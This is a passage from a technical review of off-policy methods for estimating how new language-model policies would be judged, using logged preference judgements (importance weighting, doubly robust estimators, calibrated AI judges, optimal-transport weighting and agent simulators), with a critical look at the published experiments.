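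Their experiments test the policies that DIPO trains, not the accuracy of its estimates. To imitate a bad judge, they flipped 40% of the preference labels at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the data. On film reviews, the trained policy beat its starting point in 87.4% of comparisons, against 79.9% with the mixed labels and no correction, and 96.4% with entirely correct labels. On summaries, a simpler method without the correction did slightly better than DIPO. Language models supplied the "human" labels in all the DIPO tests. Random flips are also milder than a real judge's bias, because they pull every preference probability towards one half without favouring either policy's style.

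### Refitting a reward model for the new policy

Weights can also improve the direct method by making the model accurate on the responses that matter. If no setting of the parameters matches people everywhere, the best fit to the old policy's responses generally differs from the best fit to the new policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives each old comparison the weight

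$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}$$

when refitting the reward model. It assumes support, bounded weights and a bounded loss. Under these conditions, the refitted model's loss on the new policy's responses approaches the lowest that any model of the same form could achieve. The bound on the remaining gap is proportional to the largest possible weight, so it says little about long text. Even with unlimited data the refitted model can be wrong, since it is only the best of its form.

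In the main experiment, a large reward model judged summaries in place of people. The policy had a billion parameters. Its summaries beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons after standard training, and in 71.4% after two rounds with the refitted reward model.

The evidence that the weights caused this improvement is thin. To limit variance, the language-model experiments raise every weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The method also changes the penalty on the policy's distance from an earlier version, measuring from the latest version instead of the original. In a separate single run, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty gave 67.5%, and the full two-round method gave 68.6%. Changing the penalty without refitting the reward model therefore produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained.

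### Feedback given once, at the end

Sometimes a person judges a whole session, as when a patient rates a treatment after hundreds of automatic adjustments. Reweighting the rating then requires multiplying the ratios for all the decisions, as in the health-coaching pilot. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, try to reduce this problem by dividing the final rating among the steps.

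The researchers assume that the rating is a discounted sum of rewards that the person experienced at each step but never reported. They train a neural network to estimate these rewards so that their discounted sum is close to the recorded rating, and so that similar situations and actions get similar rewards. To decide which situations are similar, they use a second network trained to compress and reconstruct the sessions. They can then apply any standard off-policy estimator to the estimated rewards.

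With a reward for each step, the weight for the third step is the product of only the first three ratios. If every ratio were 1.5, that weight would be 3.4, and the weight for a whole 12-step session would be 130. Gao and colleagues prove that weighting step by step never has a higher variance than weighting the final rating, provided the average reward at each step is not negative and later weights are positively correlated with earlier weighted rewards. The proof applies to the true step rewards, but the reconstructed rewards are predictions from a fitted model, and many different reward sequences add up to the same rating.

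The researchers tested the method on four people with Parkinson's disease, who had implants that adjusted electrical stimulation of the brain, and on a tutoring system that 1,288 statistics students used over five years. For the patients, it estimated the outcomes of six policies per patient more accurately than the alternatives did, and ranked the policies better. For the students, the researchers used four years of data to predict the results of four policies in the fifth. With a weighting estimator, reconstruction reduced the average error from 0.77 to 0.57 and raised the rank correlation from 0.4 to 0.8, but it didn't improve the choice of the best policy.

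The outcomes were only partly human judgements. Patients' satisfaction ratings made up half of their score, and measurements of grip speed and tremor made up the other half. The students' "feedback" was the change in their exam grades. The results therefore support the method more for delayed outcomes in general than for human judgements. A rank correlation over four policies can also change a great deal if two of them swap places.

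## How the estimators perform in tests and on language-model text

### Simulated queries with seven responses

In a simulation, researchers can calculate every policy's true value and compare the estimates with it. Bhargava and colleagues began with simulated queries, each with seven possible responses. They described each query and each response with four random numbers, and used the 16 products of a query's numbers with a response's numbers as features. A simulated person chose between responses according to the Plackett-Luce formula. The logging policy's parameters were a noisy copy of the person's, so the policy usually gave good responses. The parameters of the five evaluated policies were noisy copies of the logging policy's. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times with new random parameters. By default, they used two responses per list and 3,000 logged records.

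When the fitted model of the human had the correct form, SetDR had the smallest average error and the ordinary doubly robust estimator had the second smallest. IPS did worst when each list contained all seven responses, because there are 5,040 such lists and IPS needs the log to contain the right ones. SetIPS did well in the same test because its weights are all 1 when every response is on the list.

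The researchers then added random noise to the reward model's features, which made the fitted model wrong. With enough noise, the direct method became less accurate than the two IPS estimators, while the doubly robust estimators lost much less accuracy. At one fixed noise level, the direct method was the least accurate for every list length, and SetIPS was second best for lists of more than four responses. More logged records made every estimator more accurate, whether or not the reward model was correct.

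They also counted how often each estimator ranked a pair of policies in the wrong order. This test included the latent rewards behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO, which they had left out of the first comparison because the rewards are on a different scale from V(π). SetDR was among the best methods in every setting, as was the direct method when its model was correct. The researchers conclude that their estimators rank policies better than the latent rewards do. They present these results as graphs, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

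SetDR's success is surprising, because the published formula was 6.4 points too high in the running example. It probably succeeded because the simulated policies were almost deterministic. If the random numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then by a rough calculation a policy's most probable response is typically hundreds of times as probable as the next. The bias then almost disappears. For two responses with probabilities of 0.998 and 0.0015, for example, the published formula uses 0.9985 and the correct probability is 0.9980. These tests therefore provide little evidence about policies that spread their probability more evenly, like those in the running example.

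The tests might also have been unable to reveal the bias. Bhargava and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the true values, but they used the set estimator to do so in a later experiment. If they also used it here, the "true" values had the same bias as the estimates.

#### Training policies on the estimates

In that later experiment, they trained policies to maximise each estimate minus a small penalty for moving away from the logging policy, and compared the results with RLHF and DPO. They used logs of 1,000 records in three versions of the simulated problem: pairs from a uniformly random policy, pairs from a good policy, and lists of four from a uniformly random policy.

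DPO was among the best methods on all three problems. SetDR came second, and the direct method sometimes beat RLHF. The researchers describe the trained policies as comparable to those from RLHF and DPO. However, this is based on one training run per problem, with settings they chose because training was stable. They also scored the results with the set estimator, which can exaggerate agreement with people.

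### Seven fixed responses from real models

For a test on real text, Bhargava and colleagues took 500 prompts from a dataset called Nectar, which has seven responses to each prompt from popular language models. They calculated how probable each response was under two open models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, and rescaled the seven probabilities to sum to one. Phi-3 served as the logging policy. The evaluated policies were mixtures of the two models,

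$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid x) = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi_{\text{Phi-3}}(a \mid x) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{Llama 3}}(a \mid x),$$

so α = 0 is the logging policy and the evaluation gets harder as α approaches 1.

For lists of more than two responses, SetIPS was the most accurate, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, which were almost equally accurate. IPS was the worst at every list length. The direct method did well on pairs, but a constant guess of 0.5 would have done well too, because the probability of a match was close to one half on most queries. In that situation, the weights add noise and have little to correct.

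In this test, Phi-3 and Llama 3 each only assigned probabilities to seven texts from other models, as a system that picks from a stock of stored replies would. Those texts could easily be a negligible share of what Llama 3 would write by itself, so the result doesn't show that the estimators work for a model that writes freely.

The rankings probably didn't come from people either. Bhargava and colleagues don't say who ranked the responses, but they cite a report on the model Starling-7B that has "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" in its title. As far as is known, the ranker was GPT-4. The weights are calculated the same way whoever does the judging, so this is still a test of the weights, but it can't show how well the estimators work with people who are tired or inconsistent, or who disagree with each other.

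### Why long text is harder

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a whole response is the product of the weights of its tokens:

$$w(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Small differences between two models therefore accumulate. Suppose that at every token the old model chooses between two words with equal probability, and the new model chooses the first with probability 0.55. A reader would hardly notice the difference in any one sentence. The average squared weight of one token (its second moment) is

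$$0.5 \times 1.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 1.01.$$

These averages multiply if the tokens are independent or, more generally, if the average is 1.01 at every token whatever came before it. The average squared weight of a 500-token answer is then 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Dividing the number of judgements by this figure gives the effective sample size, which is about 35 for 5,000 judgements.

| Length in tokens | 51.6% instead of 50% (1.001 per token) | 55% instead of 50% (1.01 per token) | 61% instead of 50% (1.05 per token) |
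|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,900 | 4,100 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 1,850 | 38 |
| 500 | 3,030 | 35 | less than 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,840 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

The last row applies to logged comparisons of 500-token answers, because the IPS weight for V(π) includes both answers, which total 1,000 tokens. The row above applies to the reweighted estimate of the win rate by Xu and colleagues, which uses the ratio for one answer at a time.

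In the 55% example, the weights average 1, but a typical 500-token answer has a weight of about 0.08. About one answer in eight has a weight above 1. The heaviest 1%, 50 answers out of 5,000, have nearly half the total weight, so the estimate would depend heavily on a few dozen people's judgements.

Real models differ from this example because many of their tokens are nearly certain. After "the United States of", both models will almost always write "America", so the ratio for that token is close to 1. If only one token in ten involved a real choice, a 500-token answer would behave like a 50-token answer in the example, and 5,000 judgements would be worth about 3,000. Whether reuse is possible depends on the pair of models, and the developer can check this from the propensities alone.

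### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan ran a much larger test on freely written text. They took 5,000 opening messages from English conversations on Chatbot Arena, and 4,961 of these had usable probabilities for every policy. Five policies answered each message. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt. A "clone" used the same model and prompt with a different random seed. The other three were the same model with a changed prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give unhelpful and confusing answers.

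GPT-5 scored all the answers in place of human experts, and the value to estimate was its average score, so the test doesn't measure V(π) directly. A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every answer. In a step they call calibration, the researchers used a sample of the logging policy's answers with both scores to fit a curve that converts GPT-4.1 nano's scores into GPT-5's. The curve is not allowed to slope downwards, and one version also takes the length of the answer into account.

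The tests compared 13 estimators with different amounts of data, repeating each combination 50 times. The error column leaves out the unhelpful policy, but the ranking column includes it.

| Estimator | Answers it uses | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error (scores run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised IPS | Old | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| IPS with stabilised weights | Old | 47.1% | 0.025 |
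| Cheap judge, no calibration | New | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Cheap judge, calibrated, with length | New | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust, calibrated, with length | Both | 94.1% | 0.026 |

Random guessing would order half the pairs correctly on average, so both IPS estimators did worse than chance. The calibrated judge scored an impressive 94.4%, partly because the task was easy. Five policies form ten pairs, four of which include the deliberately bad policy. A method that ranked the bad policy last and guessed the other six pairs would score 70% on average.

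In the best method, each new policy writes fresh answers and the cheap judge scores them, so no weights are needed. Most of the method's success at ranking comes from this step, since the judge ordered 90.9% of the pairs correctly even without calibration. Calibration mattered more for the values themselves. The 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value without calibration, but about 95% of them did when the scores were calibrated and the intervals allowed for uncertainty in the fitted curve. When GPT-5 labelled 5% of the answers in the largest samples, the method ordered 99% of the pairs correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything.

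Replacing GPT-5 with people would probably make the task harder, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same company and may share preferences that people don't. The savings that Zhou and colleagues measured with human judgements imply correlations of only 0.35 to 0.50 between AI and human verdicts.

#### Why a high effective sample size did not help

The raw weights were almost useless because, for the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, they gave an effective sample size of only 20 to 35 answers out of the 4,961 in the log (0.4% to 0.7%). Replacing them with "stabilised" weights, which are smoother and depend only on the judge's score, raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% of the log, but the ranking stayed at the level of chance.

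Landesberg and Narayan had expected stabilisation to make IPS work, and they explain its failure with a lower limit on the standard error. Let T be a set of answers typical of the new policy. The new policy writes answers in T with probability α and the logging policy does so with probability β. The limit is

$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma_T\, \alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}} \sqrt{1 + \chi^2},$$

where n is the number of logged answers, σ_T is the smallest amount of noise in the scores within T, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their probability within T. If the old policy seldom wrote the kind of answer that the new one writes, β is small and the limit is high.

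To measure β, the researchers calculate how surprising each text is to the new model, per token. They set a cutoff that 90% of the new model's own answers fall at or below, and T contains every text at or below it, so α is 0.9. β is the share of logged answers that fall in T, and they recommend relying on a log only if β is at least 70%.

| New policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | After stabilising | Share of the log typical of the new policy (β) | Factor by which the limit grows |
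|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Changed prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

They attribute the failure mainly to poor coverage, meaning a low β, but their own figures suggest coverage is the smaller part of the problem. With α at 0.9 and β at 19%, the term α/√β is only 2.1. It is 1.3 for the policy with the changed prompt, even though that policy has the largest factor in the table. If the factor is the product of the two terms in the formula, most of it comes from χ², which represents uneven weights among answers typical of the new policy. Checking only the 70% rule would miss this. The rule also comes from a single benchmark, where only the clone passed.

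Another drawback of stabilisation is that it keeps the estimate close to the plain average of the old log. An effective sample size of 95% requires nearly equal weights, and equal weights give exactly that average. Weights with a standard deviation of s can move an estimate away from it by at most s times the standard deviation of the scores. For the unhelpful policy, s is about 0.43 after stabilising. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate must be within 9 points of the logging policy's average, even though the unhelpful policy's answers were bad on purpose.

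This also explains why stabilised IPS has a small error in the first table. The policies in that column probably have similar values, so an estimator that gives each of them roughly the old average is never far wrong, even though its estimates don't distinguish them.

The clone's 26% is a separate problem. Its true weights are all 1, so the shortfall comes entirely from errors in the calculated probabilities. These errors have such a heavy tail that the variance of the weights appears to be infinite. If so, the 26% isn't stable, and a longer log could give a lower figure.

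Adding weights to the calibrated judge didn't help either. The doubly robust estimator ordered 94.1% of the pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the judge alone, because the weights were so poor that the correction mostly added noise.

#### Checking the judge on each new policy

Calibration uses labels on the old policy's answers, so it assumes the judge's average error is the same on the new policy's answers. Landesberg and Narayan check this assumption by collecting expert labels on a small sample of each new policy's answers and testing whether the average remaining error is zero. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

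The clone, the changed prompt and the larger model passed the check. The unhelpful policy failed by a wide margin, as GPT-5's scores were 0.31 lower on average than the calibrated judge predicted. The researchers advise against reporting a value for a policy that fails, but still consider its rank valid. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini judged its own answers and overrated them by 6.5 points on average. The researchers therefore warn against letting a model judge itself without this check.

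An error of 31 points is easy to find, but smaller errors take more labels. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 labels can reliably detect an average error of about 6 points, while detecting one of 2 points takes nearly 800. A policy that passes a small audit may therefore have an error larger than the difference the developer wants to measure. The audit also requires new judgements of the new policy's answers, which the developer can use to correct the estimate by prediction-powered inference, a method that doesn't depend on the old labels.

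The researchers also tested the correction from the judge's error rates, V = (s − u)/(t − u), on 9,999 pairwise preferences from Chatbot Arena. Its typical error was 6.1 points, compared with 0.4 for calibration, partly because dividing by t − u, which was about 0.41, multiplies any mistake in the estimated rates by about 2.4. But when the calibration data had 30% or 70% wins instead of about 51%, calibration was wrong by 14 points, while the formula's bias stayed below 0.7 points. This matters for reusing old labels, because a better policy wins more often than the one it replaces.

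### Matching answers by meaning

When two models give the same advice in different words, a person would probably judge their answers alike, but IPS treats them as unrelated. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses this similarity in place of the ratio of propensities. It converts every prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to old answers that are close to the new policy's answers. The method needs no propensities, so it also works for closed models.

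The estimate has the same form as the doubly robust one:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left[g(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\right].$$

Here ĝ is an AI judge's verdict, g is the human's, the z̃ⱼ are N new answers that no human has judged, and the zᵢ are n old answers with human judgements. The weights wᵢ are never negative and sum to one. Xiang and colleagues use optimal transport to choose the weights that minimise the total distance the weighted old answers would have to move to coincide with the new ones.

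Without the smoothing added for speed and stability, the solution matches each new answer to the nearest old answer, and an old answer's weight is the share of new answers matched to it. Suppose that 60% of the new answers are closest to old answers that the AI judge overrated by 0.2, 30% to ones that it judged correctly, and 10% to ones that it underrated by 0.3. The correction is −0.12 + 0.03 = −0.09. If the judge gives the new answers an average of 0.70, the estimate is 0.61.

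#### What replaces unbiasedness

IPS with correct propensities is unbiased for a log of any size. OTROPE gives this up. Xiang and colleagues prove that it is consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of old and new answers grow. The proof has two main conditions:

- Every region of the embedding space that the new policy reaches must also be one that the old policy reaches. This is easier to satisfy than support over exact texts.
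- The judge's error must depend only on the embedding and change gradually with it, so that nearby answers have similar errors.

The second condition can fail when a small detail matters a lot. For example, two answers about a child's medicine may differ only in the dose, with one saying 5 ml and the other 50 ml. Their embeddings could be very close, but people would judge them very differently.

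The guarantee also improves very slowly with more data. The bound on the error contains a term proportional to n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of judgements and d₀ is the effective number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary. The researchers estimate d₀ at about 24 to 29 on their data. If d₀ is 24, halving this term takes nearly 17 million (2²⁴) times as many judgements, whereas halving an ordinary standard error takes four times as many. Real errors may shrink faster than this worst-case bound, but the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

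The estimate is also guaranteed to be accurate if the judge's error is small for every answer, even with poor weights, because there is little error to correct.

#### Results on real preferences

The researchers tested the method on pairwise preferences, which they describe as human, from Chatbot Arena and the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They estimated a model's win rate against a group of other models. In the Chatbot Arena tests, they used about 1,600 judgements of Koala-13B, an early open model, to estimate the win rates of GPT-4 (0.755) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.607). Five small language models acted as judges, and a trained network combined their verdicts. The table gives the average absolute error over ten repetitions.

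| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS with estimated ratios | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Doubly robust with estimated ratios | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| Unweighted correction from the old log | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| One large judge (DeepSeek-V3.1), no correction | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.164 |

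OTROPE had the smallest error in all four columns, and also when the small judges simply voted. Estimating GPT-4's win rate to within 5 points from judgements of Koala-13B is a good result, since the two models are very different. The errors of 7 to 10 points in the Claude columns are too large for most comparisons between successive versions of a model.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The true propensities were unavailable, so the IPS and doubly robust estimators used ratios from a classifier trained to tell old answers from new ones. The table therefore doesn't compare OTROPE with IPS as Bhargava and colleagues define it. The ten repetitions also shared nearly all their data. For the two GPT models, each repetition drew 1,600 judgements from the same 1,615, so the results amount to four estimates rather than forty.

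The details of the embedding matter too. The researchers compressed the embeddings to 128 numbers. Compressing them to 64 instead raised the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.010 to 0.076, only slightly below the 0.080 of the unweighted correction, but didn't change it for GPT-4. With simple word counts instead of embeddings, OTROPE was still at least as good as the alternatives in three of four tests, and the doubly robust estimator was best in the fourth.

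The researchers also compared each new answer's distance to the nearest old answer with its distance to the nearest other new answer. On Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal, which supports the first condition of the proof. On RewardBench 2 the nearest old answer was nearly six times as far away as the nearest other new answer, and the estimates were correspondingly worse. A developer can run this check before collecting or using any judgements.

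To simulate policies that are far apart, the researchers moved the new policy's responses away from the old ones, which changed the new policy's true value by 2, 4 or 6 units. With 1,000 judgements, the unweighted correction missed nearly all of the change. OTROPE had average errors of about 0.2, 1.0 and 2.9 units, so it recovered most of the smallest change but only about half of the largest. Its embedding also contained exactly the two quantities that determined the outcome, an advantage that no developer has.

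### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, for example by searching a shop's website, reading the results and clicking on an item. The weight for a logged session is the product of the weights of all its actions, and each action may have many tokens. The log also doesn't record which page the new agent would have seen after a different click.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, deal with this by using the log to train a simulator that predicts what the agent sees and what reward it receives after each action. The new agent then acts in the simulator, and its average total reward is its estimated value. The method isn't model-free, because it relies on the fitted simulator. The rewards in the tests were scores for completing tasks, such as buying the right product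 or answering a question correctly, and no person judged the sessions.

The researchers tested it on four benchmarks for agents: question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. To get policies of different quality to evaluate, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. With half the actions random, the largest ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for a session ranged from tens of millions to about 10¹⁵, depending on the benchmark.

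| Estimator | Average rank correlation with the true values |
|---|---|
| Learned simulator | +0.82 |
| Self-normalised IPS | +0.48 |
| Value function fitted to the log | +0.10 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| IPS | −0.61 |

A correlation of 1 means the estimates put the policies in the right order. Liu and colleagues think the +0.48 for self-normalised IPS is partly spurious, because weights too small for the computer to represent were tied.

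The simulator's own result is weaker evidence than it appears. Five of the six tests ranked only five policies each, and one test's confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 1. More importantly, the policies in these tests differed only in how often they acted at random, so anyone who assumed that more random actions make an agent worse could have ranked them almost perfectly without any data. The sixth test ranked ten policies from two differently trained agents, with a correlation of 0.81. This is somewhat better evidence, but most of the variation still came from the random actions.

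The method also ranks policies without showing that its value estimates are accurate. It requires access to the new agent's internal calculations, so it is unsuitable for closed models. Liu and colleagues trained their own representation of what the agent sees because a standard embedding can place two observations close together when they differ only by a negation, even if they lead to entirely different outcomes. The same problem could affect OTROPE, which uses a standard embedding. Xiang and colleagues leave the extension of their method to conversations and agents for future work.

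### Short outputs, similar policies and choices among a few tools

The poor results for weights come mostly from long answers and substantially different models. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that reusing another policy's responses may remain practical for short outputs, near-identical policies and choices among a few tools. Their main benchmark includes a near-identical policy, the clone, but neither of the other two cases, so the argument for short outputs and tool choices rests mainly on arithmetic.

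That arithmetic is favourable for short outputs. In the example where the new model chooses a word with probability 0.55 instead of 0.50, 5,000 judgements of 20-token answers are worth about 4,100. V(π) is also most informative for short answers, because a single wording can have a high probability. Plausible uses include product labels, search suggestions, one-line replies, and systems that pick from a fixed stock of replies, as in the Nectar test.

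Choices among tools are similar. Suppose an old system picked one of four tools at random, and the developer wants to know what would happen if it always searched the web. Records with a web search get a weight of 4 and the others get 0, which leaves about 1,250 usable records out of 5,000, a modest loss for a complete change of behaviour. But if the policy makes three such choices in a row, only one record in 64 is usable, or about 78 of the 5,000. The calculation also assumes that the same model writes the text after the tool has run. If the developer replaces that model too, the weights must also cover its text, and the advantage of weighting only the tool choice disappears.

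Using logged judgements to compare near-identical policies could greatly reduce the number of judgements needed, but it requires very high accuracy. If people approve of 60% of the old model's answers, and the weights of whole answers have a variance of 0.01, the new model's approval rate can differ from the old one's by at most 5 points. A little over 100 logged judgements would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points, because the errors in the two estimates almost cancel. Detecting the same difference with fresh judgements would take about 9,300 for each model.

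This works only if the weights are correct. The clone's weights should have had no variance, but an effective sample size of 26% corresponds to a variance of 2.8, which is 280 times the variance in this example. Errors of that size would hide any real difference between two similar models. A developer who runs both models on their own hardware and records the probabilities as the old model writes may get much more accurate weights, and could use the clone test to check them.
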